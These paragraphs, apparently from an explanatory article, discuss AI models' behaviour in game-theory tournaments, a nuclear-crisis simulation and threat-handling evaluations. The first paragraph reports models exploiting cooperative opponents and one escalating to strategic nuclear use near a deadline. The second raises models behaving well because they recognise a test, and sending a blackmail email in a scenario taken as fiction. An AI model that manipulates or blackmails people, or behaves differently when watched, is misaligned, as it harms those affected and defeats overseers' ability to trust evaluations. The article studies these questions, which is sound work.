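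Some evidence suggests that models have more lasting tendencies. Payne and a colleague had earlier run repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne sees striking parallels between these results and the nuclear simulation, although the simulation used a later generation of models. But GPT-5.2, which looked passive in open-ended games, was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, so an opponent who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

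Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* argues that behavioural studies mostly prove that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions, and reveal less about when and why it does so. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Evaluations of how models handle threats could therefore mislead in either direction. A model might refuse firmly in an evaluation but concede when its user's money is really at risk, or it might send a blackmail email in a scenario it takes to be fiction but never do so in a real office.

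Language models have an advantage over people here, because someone with access to the same model and prompt can run it many times to estimate how it will respond. The three-step method may be especially easy to inspect because its instructions for detecting and rewriting threats are in plain language, whereas fine-tuning changes millions of numbers inside the model. Alice would still need proof that Bob's system runs those instructions and that he can't switch them off after she has threatened to burn her money.
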